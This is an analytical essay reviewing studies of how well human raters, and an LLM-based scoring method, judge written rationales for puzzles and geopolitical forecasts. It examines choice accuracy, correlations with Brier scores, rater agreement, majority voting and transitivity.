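The novices scored 87% on one critical-reasoning problem and 36% on the other, though both tested the same skill. The small number of wrong rationales may explain the gap. Only about two of the second problem's 13 rationales gave a wrong answer, so every scored pair included one of these two. If one of them beat the right answers nine times in ten and the other four times in ten, choice accuracy would be 35%, so a single persuasive mistake could produce a result like the novices'. The experts never judged this problem, so we can't tell whether they would have recognized the mistake. The 98% on the matrix has the same weakness, since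 it mainly shows that one team wrote a rationale that raters rarely chose.

The experts, unlike the novices, chose much more accurately on problems where the teams had done better. The correlation between the teams' success and the experts' choice accuracy is about 0.93 across the experts' nine problems, and about 0.82 without the flying-licence problem. With so few problems, this is only suggestive. It could mean that right answers to easier problems come with clearer reasons, which the method depends on. But the experts may also have been able to solve the same problems as the teams. And since they saw many rationales for each problem, they could have noticed which answer was most common and distrusted the others. Showing each rater only one pair per problem would prevent this.

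### Larger teams

Marcoci and colleagues also predicted that larger teams would write better-justified rationales. A larger team is more likely to have a member who finds the solution and persuades the others. Unlike accuracy, team size can be used to test raters' choices even when both answers are right.

The prediction held up. The researchers estimated that novices would prefer the rationale of a team of 21 to that of a team of 5 with a probability of 0.82, and experts with a probability of 0.85. Size mattered less among the larger teams. Novices preferred teams of 21 to teams of 10 with a probability of 0.65, and experts were close to indifferent between teams of 15 and teams of 10, at 0.52. Most of the effect is therefore the difference between teams of five and larger teams. There were only four teams of five, so one or two poor ones would have a large influence on the result. The team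 sizes are also nominal, because many members did nothing.

The same article reports correlations that are hard to reconcile with these probabilities. On the shared material, the correlation between team size and win rate (the share of its comparisons that a rationale wins) was only 0.16 for the experts and 0.18 for the novices. The gap is too big to explain by the fact that large teams sometimes write bad rationales, which naturally weakens a correlation based on single rationales. If the experts' probabilities described their actual choices, teams of 21 would have won about 66% of their comparisons and teams of five about 29%. The spread of win rates is limited when every rationale is compared with every other, so differences this large would require a correlation of at least about 0.35.

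The article doesn't reconcile the two results. The probabilities come from a Bayesian statistical model and need not match the raw shares, which may explain the difference. The safest conclusion is that rationales from larger teams won more often, though how much more often is unclear.

The researchers also use the weak correlations to argue that larger teams did not win simply by writing more. Larger teams did write longer rationales (the correlation was 0.33) and give more accurate answers (0.35). But if length explained their wins, they reason, team size should have been more closely related to winning.

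Win rates, or how often raters preferred a team's rationale, correlated moderately with the accuracy of the team's answer. The correlation was 0.41 for experts and 0.34 for novices. The number of people assigned to a team predicted accuracy about as well as the novices' win rates did.

### Nine seconds

Novices took a median of about 9 seconds to choose, and experts about 14. Two rationales of average length total 324 words and would take well over a minute to read at an ordinary pace. Marcoci and colleagues explain that most comparisons involved texts the rater had already read. The mean times, 30 seconds for novices and 27 for experts, are much longer than the medians because the slow first readings raise them.

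This explanation is plausible on the numbers. A novice who judged 26 pairs for one problem looked at 52 texts, but no problem had more than 18 different ones. For the experts, with nearly 390 pairs each and about 150 rationales in all, repeats were even more common. (The number of pairs per novice varied widely, though, so those who judged only a few had mostly new texts to read.)

If the explanation is right, raters seldom compared two arguments line by line. They more likely formed an impression of each text on first reading and later compared those impressions. This makes the method quick, which the researchers consider an advantage. It also means that a rater who misjudges a text once will probably misjudge it in every pair where it appears.

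Speed doesn't seem to have held the novices back. In the conference paper, Marcoci and colleagues report a correlation of −0.11 between the median time novices spent on a problem and their choice accuracy on it, or −0.35 on the nine problems that the experts also judged. For the experts it was 0.07. The researchers read the first figure as a small tendency for quicker judgements to be more accurate. But the correlation is across problems, not individual choices. Novices may have been quick and accurate on the matrix because the one wrong rationale was easy to spot, and a rater who hurried on any given problem might still have done worse.

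### Why the conference paper has higher figures

The conference paper reports higher figures, 68% for novices and 78% for experts, from the same choices by the same people.

One reason is that Marcoci and colleagues originally counted majorities. They counted a pair as a success if at least two of the three novices picked the rationale behind the more accurate answer. In the journal article, they counted each choice separately. Majorities cancel out some individual errors, so they do better when most raters choose correctly. On the first critical-reasoning problem, 87% of the novices' choices were correct, but 95% of their majorities were. On the second, where most choices were wrong, both figures were 36%.

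The averaging seems to have changed as well. The conference figures match an average that counts each problem equally. The journal figures look like averages over all choices, which give more weight to problems with more scored pairs. The experts' worst problem, the flying licence, had about 100 scored pairs, while one of their best, the matrix, had 15, so the worst counted about seven times as much.

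Averaging the journal's results over problems instead gives 65% for the novices and 81% for the experts. On this basis, counting majorities raised the novices' score by three points and lowered the experts' by three. Only two experts judged each pair, so there was no majority when they disagreed, and how the researchers handled those cases may have contributed to the drop.

The experts' true figure could thus reasonably be put at 74%, 78% or 81%. The lowest applies to a scored pair drawn at random from this collection, and the highest to single choices on a typical problem. The conference paper also reports that the experts would reach 82% without the flying-licence problem. Leaving that problem out is defensible because so many of its pairs compare two wrong answers, but the argument would have been stronger if the researchers had made it before seeing the results.

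### How firm the results are

The journal article reports a standard error of 1% for both overall percentages. A standard error indicates how far a result is likely to be off by chance, so 1% suggests great precision. The published errors are about what one gets by treating every choice as independent. On the matrix, for example, 15 pairs and three novices per pair make 45 choices. If 44 were correct, that is 98% with a standard error of 2%, as published. But all 45 choices concern the same wrong rationale, so they are closer to one observation than to 45.

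A more cautious calculation counts each problem as a single observation. The novices' average of 65% then has a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true averages that fit the data) of 57% to 73%, and the experts' average of 81% has an interval of 67% to 94%. Both intervals are still well above chance. On the nine shared problems, the experts' average lead is nine points, but the data fit any average lead from one to 17 points.

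Even these intervals are probably too narrow, since the same 18 teams wrote the rationales for all the problems and the same six experts judged them. A new set of teams could include more writers who are wrong and persuasive, and a new set of experts could be better or worse at judging. The researchers also discarded some poor-quality answers, which may have made the raters' task harder because those answers would have been easy to reject.

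The choice of problems also limits how widely the findings apply. Marcoci and colleagues chose problems that covered many kinds of group task, but every problem had to have a solution. IARPA reports that in 2020 about 100 Australian researchers used the SWARM platform to analyse ways of relaxing COVID-19 restrictions. Raters have less to check on a subject like that, and in the experiment novices scored near chance on several of the problems where checking was hard.

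No one appears to have repeated the experiment with new teams and new problems. The closest later test, *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026), used a different task and measure, and two members of the original team worked on it. It studied forecasts of world events whose rationales other forecasters had rated on a five-point scale. The correlation between a rationale's average rating and the accuracy of its forecast was 0.07.

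## Do well-rated rationales go with more accurate forecasts?

Forecasts are a better test than the Linda puzzle of whether people recognise good reasoning when they can't know the answer, because raters can solve the puzzle themselves. Once a forecasting question's deadline has passed, researchers can check which forecasts were closer. The main studies of this kind asked raters to score one rationale at a time on a five-point scale, rather than choose between two. Their results are therefore correlations, which need converting before they can be compared with choice accuracy.

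### One forecast and many

The usual measure of a forecast's error is the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gives a coup a 30% chance scores (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 if there is no coup and (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 if there is one. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

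Because some questions are harder than others, Karvetski and colleagues, whose 2026 study is the main source of evidence here, compared each forecast with the median of other people's last 11 forecasts on the same question. If that median was 40% and no coup took place, the median's score is 0.16, and the person who said 30% did better by 0.07. If there was a coup, the median's score is 0.36, and that person did worse by 0.13.

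To measure each forecaster's accuracy, the researchers took the difference between their Brier score and the average forecaster's on each question, then averaged these differences over a season. They left out people with fewer than ten suitable rationales. They scored people on every day that a question was open, so this measure rewards those who updated their forecasts as news came in. The measure for single forecasts uses only a person's first forecast on each question.

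### Two sets of ratings

The first set of ratings comes from ACE, a geopolitical forecasting tournament that IARPA sponsored from 2011 to 2015. In the last season, the organisers showed selected rationales as "tips" to forecasters on a parallel platform. After making their own forecasts on the same questions, these forecasters rated the tips' usefulness from 1 to 5 without seeing the accompanying probabilities. The scale referred to CHAMPS KNOW, a ten-item checklist that the tournament's winning team had taught its forecasters. The checklist included comparing the case with similar past cases, hunting for information, and allowing for rare events that could upset the forecast.

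Karvetski and colleagues kept only yes-or-no questions, and only rationales with at least ten words and three ratings. That left 58,104 ratings of 5,190 rationales, about 11 each. The correlation between average rating and accuracy was 0.07 across individual forecasts, but 0.40 across the 141 forecasters who had written at least ten of these rationales.

The second set comes from Team Dynamics, an experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute on how discussion in teams affects forecasts. Participants wrote the rationales before their teams had talked. For each quantity they forecast, they gave three values, which they thought the true figure had a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. The scoring rule penalises each value for its distance from the true figure. For the 25% value, the penalty for overshooting is three times the penalty for undershooting by the same amount, and for the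 75% value it's the other way round. The researchers then ranked the forecasts on each question from worst to best. Other participants had rated how helpful each rationale was for updating their own forecasts. The correlation between these ratings and forecast accuracy was 0.19 across 42,809 rationales and 0.33 across 2,221 forecasters.

Karvetski and colleagues wanted to know whether a program could do better than the raters. They had GPT-4o, an LLM from 2024, give each rationale 0, 1 or 2 points for each of sixty patterns of reasoning, such as using past cases or statistics, or reducing a complicated situation to a simple story. They then combined the points into a single score, using a regression on earlier ACE data to find the weights that best predicted accuracy.

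| Correlation with accuracy | Human ratings | LLM-based score |
|---|---|---|
| ACE, single forecasts | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| ACE, forecasters | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Team Dynamics, single forecasts | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Team Dynamics, forecasters | 0.33 | 0.46 |

The LLM-based score tracked accuracy clearly better than the human ratings did for single forecasts in ACE and for forecasters in Team Dynamics. Its lead for forecasters in ACE could be due to chance, though it was statistically significant when the researchers also included forecasters with fewer rated rationales. The human ratings did slightly better for single forecasts in Team Dynamics. The researchers treat that small lead as highly significant, but all 42,809 rationales concern the same 24 questions, and a different set of questions might well have reversed it.

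The comparison in ACE favored the LLM, which was given the probability when the raters weren't. This probably matters a good deal, because the pattern with the largest positive weight in the main analysis of ACE was whether the forecast and the rationale agreed, which the raters couldn't judge. The regression was also fitted to thousands of earlier forecasts with known outcomes, whereas the raters applied a checklist. And GPT-4o's training data ran to October 2023, so it may have included the outcomes of the events of 2011 to 2015. The Team Dynamics questions resolved in the summer of 2025, which rules out that last advantage, and there the score's correlation for single forecasts was 0.16 instead of 0.23.

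### From a correlation to a choice

A correlation of 0.07 sounds very small, and one way to judge it is to ask how often the higher-rated of two rationales would have the more accurate forecast. Suppose that ratings and accuracy together follow a normal distribution (the two-dimensional version of the bell curve) with correlation *r*. Draw two rationales at random. The difference between their ratings and the difference between their accuracies then also have correlation *r*, and the better-rated rationale has the better forecast whenever the two differences have the same sign. The probability of this is

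0.5 + arcsin(*r*) / π

with the arcsine in radians. When *r* is 0 this comes to 50%, and when *r* is 1 it comes to 100%. The arcsine comes from geometry. With the axes suitably scaled, a pair of differences is equally likely to point in any direction, and the formula is the share of directions in which both differences have the same sign.

For single forecasts, the ACE correlation of 0.07 implies that the better-rated rationale would accompany the more accurate forecast in about 52% of pairs. The Team Dynamics correlation of 0.19 implies about 56%. With the LLM-based score, the figures would be 57% for ACE and 55% for Team Dynamics. All four are closer to chance (50%) than the 62% that novices achieved on problems with known solutions.

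The conversion is rough. Brier scores don't follow a bell curve, because a few confident mistakes score far worse than the typical error. The formula also pairs rationales from any two questions, while a rater in a forced-choice experiment compares two answers to the same question. And the correlations use averages over several raters, whereas the novices' 62% counts individual choices. A single forecast rater would presumably do slightly worse than 52% or 56%, so the true gap between puzzles and forecasts may be wider than it looks. Comparing correlations directly leads to the same conclusion, since the novices' win rates on the puzzles correlated with accuracy at 0.34.

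For forecasters, the ACE correlation of 0.40 converts to about a 63% chance that, of two people who have each written ten or more rationales, the one with the higher average rating is the better forecaster. The percentage is almost the same as the novices' result on the puzzles, but it measures something different. A reader with only two texts to compare can't expect to do as well.

### How much chance hides

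The figures for single forecasts are so low partly because outcomes depend on luck. Suppose there is really a 30% chance of a coup, and one forecaster says 30% while another says 50%. The first scores 0.09 if there is no coup and 0.49 if there is one, while the second scores 0.25 either way (lower is better). So a rater who could always tell which forecast was better founded would pick the one that scored better only 70% of the time.

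A perfect rater does even worse if the second forecaster says 10% instead. When there is no coup, that forecaster scores 0.01 and beats the 0.09 of the person who correctly put the chance at 30%, so the rater would be marked wrong seven times in ten. Over many such questions, the person who says 30% still does better, averaging 0.21 against 0.25, because a 10% forecast scores 0.81 whenever the coup happens. Choice accuracy doesn't reflect the size of these errors. On a yes-or-no question, it counts the higher forecast as more accurate if the event happens and the lower one if it doesn't, so a single surprising event can reverse the result for nearly every pair of rationales on that question.

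Averaging over questions removes luck slowly. Suppose events have a true chance of 50%, and one person always says 50% while another always says 60%. The first always scores 0.25. The second scores 0.16 or 0.36 depending on the outcome, or 0.26 on average. The difference in skill is 0.01 per question, while luck moves the second person's score by 0.1 in either direction. The chance that luck outweighs skill falls to about 16% only after 100 questions, a figure that *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) derives in its analysis of prediction tournaments. Ten questions, the minimum for a forecaster in the ACE analysis, are far too few to separate two people this close in skill, although larger differences show up in fewer questions.

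The same pattern appears in the ACE data. Karvetski and colleagues found that a forecaster's accuracy in one season had an average correlation of 0.70 with their accuracy in the next, but its correlation with the accuracy of a single forecast was only 0.13. By the same conversion, someone who always chose the forecaster with the better track record would be right about 54% of the time. The 56% for helpfulness ratings in Team Dynamics is respectable by comparison, even allowing for the different questions and scoring.

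Chance doesn't account for everything, though. In ACE, the LLM-based score reached 0.23 when measured against the same outcomes as the raters' judgments. So the raters missed some signs of accuracy that could be detected, at least by someone who could also see the probability.

Scoring forecasters by their distance from a combined forecast, instead of from the actual outcomes, could reduce the noise. Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) did this in *WOMAC*, building the combined forecast afterwards from everyone's predictions and tuning it to the outcomes. Among the 1,683 people who answered all 50 questions in a public prediction contest from 2023, these scores predicted people's performance on other questions better than ordinary scores did. Using this method on rated rationales might show more clearly how well raters judge, but it would also penalise forecasters who had good reasons to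 disagree with everyone else, and raters who recognised those reasons.

The correlations are much larger for forecasters than for single forecasts partly because averaging cancels much of the luck. Another reason may be that people who take forecasting seriously write fuller rationales and also update more often, and frequent updating improves a forecaster's score. The raters could then have been picking out diligent people without being able to tell which of those people's arguments were good.

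### Better at spotting the bad ones

A correlation can also hide that ratings are useful in only part of their range. Karvetski and colleagues sorted the ACE rationales into nine equal groups by average rating. Forecasts in the lowest group did worse than the crowd by 0.10 on average, and those in the third-lowest group by only 0.05. Accuracy did not reliably improve above that group, and within both the middle third and the top third of the rationales, higher-rated forecasts were no more accurate than lower-rated ones.

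The LLM-based score showed a similar but stronger pattern. Its lowest-scored group did worse than the crowd by 0.18 and its third-lowest by 0.05, and the gains above that were small. In Team Dynamics, accuracy rose more evenly with the human ratings. It rose most across the bottom third but kept rising through the middle and the top, which may be why these ratings tracked accuracy better overall than those in ACE.

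The asymmetry has a plausible explanation. Readers can spot a mistake in a rationale that is serious enough to spoil the forecast, such as forgetting how little time is left before the deadline. But competent forecasters often give similar probabilities, so their forecasts differ little in accuracy regardless of which rationale is better written. Most of the remaining difference is due to luck.

This matters for forced choice because a rater must pick one rationale even when both are decent. If forecasts behave as they did in ACE, raters' choices would be informative mostly when one rationale is obviously bad, and little better than chance when both are decent. A study could therefore report much higher choice accuracy just by including more bad rationales. The ratings would be more useful for setting aside the worst rationales than for finding the best one.

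Even setting aside the forecasts with the worst rationales may not help much when there are many to combine. Karvetski and colleagues took the first thirty forecasts on each question and kept only those whose rationales had the highest LLM-based scores. This brought little improvement, especially when they combined the forecasts by taking the median, which already gives little weight to outliers. Ranking the forecasters by past accuracy, or by the LLM-based scores of all their rationales, worked better.

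### Longer rationales, higher ratings

Raters in ACE gave higher marks to longer rationales. The correlation between a rationale's average rating and the square root of its word count was 0.62. The square root accounts for extra words making less difference in a text that is already long, so going from 25 words to 100 counts as much as going from 100 to 225.

A rationale's length said almost nothing about how accurate its forecast was. The correlation between the two was −0.03 among the rated rationales and between −0.01 and 0.01 among all 55,463 that the researchers analysed. In Team Dynamics, where raters answered a different question about different forecasts, length again correlated with their ratings. The correlation was 0.53, higher than for any of the sixty reasoning patterns.

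Besides longer rationales, the raters favoured those full of checkable facts and marked down those that relied on gut feeling or vague generalities. These preferences mostly matched what went with accuracy, but the raters misjudged how much each feature mattered. When Karvetski and colleagues put length and all the reasoning patterns into one regression, length had the largest weight in predicting the ratings. Extreme confidence had the largest weight in predicting accuracy; it went with worse forecasts but hardly affected the ratings.

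Across the ACE forecasters, the correlation between the length of their rationales and their accuracy was 0.24. People who write more are somewhat better forecasters, but a given forecast is no better for having a long rationale. A rater who favours long rationales will therefore look more skilful when researchers average by forecaster than when they examine individual rationales.

*Assessing Objective Recommendation Quality through Political Forecasting* (Schwartz, Rouhizadeh and colleagues, 2017) studied readers who rated forecasting tips and could then revise their own forecasts. Higher-rated tips led more readers to revise (correlation 0.45). But among the 4,317 tips that changed at least one forecast, ratings were almost uncorrelated with whether the revisions improved accuracy (0.01). Longer tips also led more readers to revise (0.24), but length was almost uncorrelated with improvement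 (0.02).

So in this setting the ratings measured persuasiveness better than helpfulness to the reader. The 0.01 is probably too low, because the researchers had only one revision for many tips, and whether a single revision helps is largely luck. However, a program that the researchers trained on the wording of the tips partly predicted which ones would help, with a correlation of 0.21 for tips that had led to more than three revisions.

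### Comparison classes

If overall ratings are a weak guide, a reader might do better to look for one specific kind of reasoning. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022) tested the use of comparison classes, which means asking how often similar events have happened before, in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*. They give the example of a 2019 question about whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer-range ballistic missile that summer. One forecaster argued that Kim Jong Un goes to great lengths for attention when he feels ignored. Another noted that the last known launch of this kind was in 2017. The second rationale contains a fact from which a reader could start to estimate a probability.

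The researchers trained a program to detect the use of comparison classes from words such as "year", "last" and "average". They then correlated each forecaster's average score with their accuracy. The correlation was 0.18 for 485 online workers in a 2019 tournament. In ACE it was 0.32 across 1,948 cases, each covering one forecaster in one year. In both tournaments, the use of comparison classes predicted accuracy better than the length of the rationale did.

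Forecasters' own reports of their reasoning were less informative. In the final year of ACE, they could tick a box to say they had considered a comparison class. Ticking it correlated with accuracy at 0.15, compared with 0.33 for the program's analysis of what they had written. A rater who sees the text may therefore have better evidence of how a forecaster reasoned than the forecaster's own report.

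These correlations are again for forecasters, not single forecasts. In the 2026 study, Karvetski and colleagues applied the same program to individual ACE rationales, and neither it nor any other older text measure correlated above 0.03 with the forecast's accuracy. A single mention of a base rate is weak evidence that a forecast is accurate, since the writer may have chosen an unsuitable set of past cases or the event may be an exception, so a habit of looking for base rates is more informative.

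It is less clear whether better-looking reasoning improves forecasts. In the last year of ACE, the organisers judged some forecasters by how well their rationales followed the CHAMPS KNOW checklist. The 2022 paper by Karvetski and colleagues estimates that this added about 21 words to a rationale but only 0.04 standard deviations to accuracy. Working in a team added 0.18 standard deviations to accuracy and only about 9 words. Forecasters evidently wrote more because they knew someone would grade their rationales.

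The tournament's organisers randomly assigned some newcomers to a course in probability. When the 2026 study compared 214 of them with 199 untrained newcomers, the trained group used more statistical reasoning and more facts in their rationales, but the two groups' forecasts were almost equally accurate. The groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit, and the 2022 paper found a benefit of 0.09 standard deviations across the whole tournament. But if people can learn to write like good forecasters faster than they learn to forecast well, a rater's preference for that style will become less informative as more people adopt it.

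## What does agreement among raters show?

When a question has no known answer, researchers can't calculate choice accuracy, so they often fall back on inter-rater agreement, which is how often two raters make the same choice on the same pair. In the experiment on problems with known answers, Marcoci and colleagues found that two novices agreed on 70.6% of pairs and two experts on 81.0%. Two people choosing at random would agree on 50%.

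Percentages like these are hard to compare across tasks. When Karvetski and colleagues divided five-point ratings of forecasting rationales into high (4 or 5) and low, two raters agreed 68.6% of the time, almost as often as the novices. But Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.12, so most ratings must have fallen in the same category. In a forced choice, where chance agreement is 50%, the novices' figure corresponds to a kappa of about 0.41 and the experts' to about 0.62.

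Marcoci and colleagues count the experts' higher agreement as further evidence that the method is valid. They had expected a bigger gap, and suspect that many rationales were so alike that raters had to guess. Experts would agree more if they saw the quality of reasoning more clearly. But all six had studied and taught logic, so they may also have learned to like the same kind of writing.

Disagreement limits how accurate raters can be. If one answer in a pair is more accurate and two raters disagree, exactly one of them has chosen correctly. Novices disagreed on 29.4% of pairs, so half of their choices on those pairs, or 14.7% of all their choices, would be wrong. Their accuracy could be at most about 85%, and as low as about 15% if they were wrong every time they agreed.

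### More agreement than accuracy can explain

Raters agreed far more often than they would have if their choices were independent. If every novice had a 62.2% chance of choosing correctly on every pair, regardless of what other novices chose, two novices would both be right 0.622 × 0.622 = 39% of the time and both wrong 0.378 × 0.378 = 14% of the time, so they would agree on 53% of pairs. The same calculation for experts, whose choice accuracy was 74.4%, gives 62%.

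The excess could simply mean that some pairs are easier than others. If all novices chose correctly on 24% of pairs and tossed a coin on the rest, their choice accuracy would still be 62%, but they would agree on 62% of pairs instead of 53%.

Uneven difficulty can't raise agreement any further than that, unless there are pairs that most raters get wrong. To see why, take any pair and call the share of raters who would choose correctly *p*. Two raters picked at random agree with probability

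*p* × *p* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *p*)

This is a weighted average of *p* and 1 − *p*, so it can't be greater than the larger of the two. When at least half of the raters are right, the larger one is *p*, so agreement is at most *p*. If that holds for every pair, average agreement is at most average choice accuracy.

Both groups exceeded this limit. The novices agreed on 70.6% of pairs and had a choice accuracy of 62.2%, while the experts agreed on 81.0% and had an accuracy of 74.4%. Apparently, most raters chose the rationale behind the less accurate answer on some pairs.

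The accuracy and agreement percentages cover different pairs, though, because Marcoci and colleagues left tied pairs out of accuracy but kept them in agreement. The published margins of error for agreement confirm this. They are the margins expected if all pairs were included, at 1.18 points for the novices (1,915 pairs, with three comparisons between raters on each) and 2.26 for the experts (1,162 pairs). A problem with many ties, such as the matrix, therefore counts heavily towards agreement and hardly at all towards accuracy. Neither article reports agreement on the scored pairs alone, but readers can calculate it from the data the researchers posted online.

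The published results for each problem allow a rough correction. Weighting each problem's choice accuracy by all of its pairs, including the tied ones, raises the novices' accuracy from 62% to about 67% and the experts' from 74% to about 82%. If raters agree about as often on a problem's tied pairs as on its scored ones, shared error is still needed to explain the novices' agreement but no longer needed to explain the experts'.

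The second critical-reasoning problem gives more direct evidence about the novices. Only 36% of their choices on its scored pairs were correct, which couldn't happen if at least half of all novices would choose correctly on each pair. This shows that novices can share a mistake, but it doesn't show how often they do, because the scored pairs involve only about two wrong rationales.

### Why more votes don't fix a shared taste

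Researchers often deal with unreliable raters by asking more of them and going with the majority. If each rater is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, a majority of three is right with probability

3*p*² − 2*p*³

which counts the cases where all three are right and those where exactly two are. At 62.2%, this gives 68%. With 101 such raters the majority would be right 99% of the time. The general result is Condorcet's jury theorem, which says that a large enough majority is almost certain to be right if its members vote independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong.

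A simple model shows what happens when raters share a taste. Suppose a rater's impression of a pair is the sum of three parts, and that the rater picks whichever rationale comes out ahead:

- A correct answer adds 1 to the impression of its rationale.
- Style favours one rationale or the other by an amount that varies from pair to pair, with a standard deviation of 2. All raters see the same difference in style.
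- Each rater's own noise, from mood or a lapse of attention, has a standard deviation of 2.5.

Style and noise together have a standard deviation of √(2² + 2.5²), or 3.2. If both follow a bell curve, an advantage of 1 leads a single rater to choose correctly 62% of the time, about the same rate as the novices. Adding raters averages out the noise but not the style, which affects all raters in the same way. Even with unlimited raters, the majority is right only when style doesn't outweigh the advantage of 1, which happens on 69% of pairs. On the other 31%, most raters prefer the wrong rationale, and adding raters makes a wrong majority more likely.

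| Number of raters | Majority correct, independent mistakes | Majority correct, shared taste |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 62% |
| 3 | 68% | 65% |
| 101 | 99% | 69% |
| No limit | 100% | 69% |

Two raters in this model agree on 65% of pairs, about three points more than their choice accuracy. So raters can share many errors even when they agree only slightly more often than they choose correctly.

The real novices gained about as little from voting as the model predicts. When Marcoci and colleagues took majorities of three in the conference paper, the novices' average over the problems rose from 65% to 68%. The formula for independent raters, applied to each problem separately, gives an average of 70%, so the majorities gained about three points instead of five. This comparison uses only scored pairs, which avoids the trouble with ties. It shows that the novices' choices were not independent.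 It doesn't prove that most novices got any particular pair wrong, since a mixture of very easy pairs and pure guesses would also make voting less useful.

Condorcet's jury theorem requires that nothing connects the jurors' votes except whether the defendant is guilty. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, explain that this independence is hard to get because jurors see the same body of evidence, and if it is misleading, it misleads all of them. Raters likewise all read the same two texts. A very large majority can establish how readers judge those texts, but that judgment may be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes later theorems in which even extremely large groups can be wrong.

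In the forecasting tournament, average ratings were reliable but a poor guide to accuracy. The correlation between two raters' scores was only 0.33, but each rationale had about 11 ratings, and averaging removes much of the noise. The Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts the reliability of an average from the correlation between single ratings, implies that two such averages from different sets of 11 raters would correlate at about 0.84. Yet the average rating was far more closely related to a rationale's length than to the accuracy of its forecast, so adding raters would have measured the group's preference for long rationales more precisely.

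### Stable rankings of poor answers

Rankings can be just as stable when they are inaccurate. For the nine problems that both groups judged, Marcoci and colleagues ranked the rationales first using all three novices' choices on every pair, then using only one novice's choice, picked at random. The correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.92. They were bound to be similar, because the single choice was also one of the three, and because each rationale's place depends on about 15 comparisons, which reduces the effect of individual lapses.

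The stability of a ranking can be a misleading guide to whether raters prefer more accurate answers. The flying-licence problem had one of the more stable rankings, with a correlation of 0.95, but novices picked the rationale with the more accurate answer only 52% of the time. Their preferences were evidently consistent but had almost nothing to do with which answers were closer to 67%. The matrix problem had the least stable ranking, at 0.81, and the highest choice accuracy, at 98%. Nearly all its rationales gave the right answer, so most of the ranking depended on small differences between them.

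### Do the choices form a consistent order?

Transitivity is another check that needs no answer key. If raters prefer A to B and B to C, they should also prefer A to C. If they prefer C to A, the three choices form a loop that no ranking can fit. *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method* (2017) traces the usual index of consistency to the statisticians Kendall and Babington Smith, and notes that many such loops are a reason to doubt the ranking.

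Marcoci and colleagues report that 73.9% of novice triplets and 90.35% of expert triplets satisfied transitivity. The novices' figure is slightly below the 75% expected from random choices. The three choices in a triplet can come out in eight ways, and only two of those violate transitivity (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, or the reverse).

The 17 rationales typical of this study form 680 triplets. Random choices would make an average of 170 of these loops, and the maximum is 204, so at least 70% of triplets are free of loops whatever the raters choose. The standard test, described in R Documentation's *circular {eba}*, therefore compares the number of loops with the number expected from random choices.

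It would be very odd if novices who agreed on 71% of pairs were no more consistent than coin tosses. The article doesn't specify how the researchers measured consistency, which could explain the result. Instead of counting triplets, they may have taken every case where A beat B and B beat C and checked how often A also beat C. Random choices would pass this check 50% of the time, because the choice between A and C wouldn't depend on the other two. Loops would also lower the score more, because each contains three such chains, all of which fail, while a consistent triplet contains only one, which holds. If 73.9% of chains held, then 89% of the novices' triplets were free of loops. The experts' 90.35% would become 97%.

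The second way of counting fits the novices' other results much better. Consider a model in which the novices' choices follow a common ranking, with just enough random noise for two of them to agree on 70.6% of pairs. If quality and noise both follow a bell curve, about 90% of triplets would be free of loops and 74% of chains would hold. The 74% is almost exactly the reported figure. The experts' results are less decisive, because the model predicts 95% of triplets or 87% of chains, and the reported 90% lies between the two. So the novices were probably well above chance, but someone would have to recount the published choices to be sure.

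Transitivity was higher in studies of short arguments. Toledo, Gretz and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment*, found that 96.2% of 892 triplets were transitive for arguments of 8 to 36 words on topics such as flu vaccination. Gleize, Shnarch and colleagues (2019), in *Are You Convinced?*, found that 99% of 1,899 triplets were transitive for sentences of evidence from Wikipedia. Marcoci and colleagues attribute the difference to the longer texts in their own study and, for the novices, to a lack of expertise.

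How the other researchers prepared their data probably matters at least as much. Toledo and colleagues had about 16 valid judgments per pair and went by the majority, which removes most individual noise. They also used only pairs in which the two arguments' individual quality scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, differed by at least 0.2. If all three pairs in a triplet meet that condition, the best and worst arguments are at least 0.4 apart, so a loop is unlikely. Gleize and colleagues required at least seven valid judgments per pair and discarded pairs where the majority was smaller than 60%. Their individual raters had an average kappa of only 0.33, lower than the 0.41 implied by the novices' agreement on much longer texts. The 99% figure therefore comes from large majorities on fairly clear cases and is little evidence of how consistent one reader would be.

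In *Which argument is more convincing?*, Habernal and Gurevych (2016) gave each of the five raters per pair the option of calling the two arguments equally convincing. They then built an ordering of the arguments on each topic, adding one pair at a time and leaving out any verdict that would create a loop. On an average topic, they had to leave out about 35 of roughly 400 pairs when "equal" verdicts were removed, and about 132 of 500 when they were included. They conclude that people find it easier to be consistent about which argument is better than about which arguments are equal, which is a point in favour of forced choice.

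Raters can be consistent and agree with each other while judging texts by the wrong quality. Raters who always picked the longer text would never produce a loop (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A), and they would agree perfectly with each other. A crowd's choices can come close to following this rule without any instruction to do so. Gleize and colleagues tested the rule on a cleaned set of Habernal and Gurevych's argument pairs and found that the crowd had chosen the longer argument 77% of the time.

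## Is comparing two rationales better than scoring each one?

Nobody seems to have tested directly whether comparing rationales in pairs tracks accuracy better than scoring each one. A direct test would have some raters score a set of rationales and others compare the same rationales in pairs, then check both sets of judgments against known answers. The novices' choices on the puzzles correlated more strongly with accuracy than the ratings of forecasts did, but forecasting is a different task, in which luck plays a much larger part. The evidence on the two formats comes from school essays, photographs and simple estimates, and it mostly favours comparison, though by less than its enthusiasts suggest.

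### What each format asks of a rater

A rater who gives a rationale 4 out of 5 needs a standard for what deserves a 4 and has to apply it to every later text. Some raters are more generous than others, and the same rater may become harsher after reading a few good rationales. Comparison avoids this problem because a harsh rater and a generous one can both see that one text is better than another. Marcoci and colleagues add that comparing is quicker and takes less mental effort, and they blame cognitive biases for the low agreement among people who score arguments.

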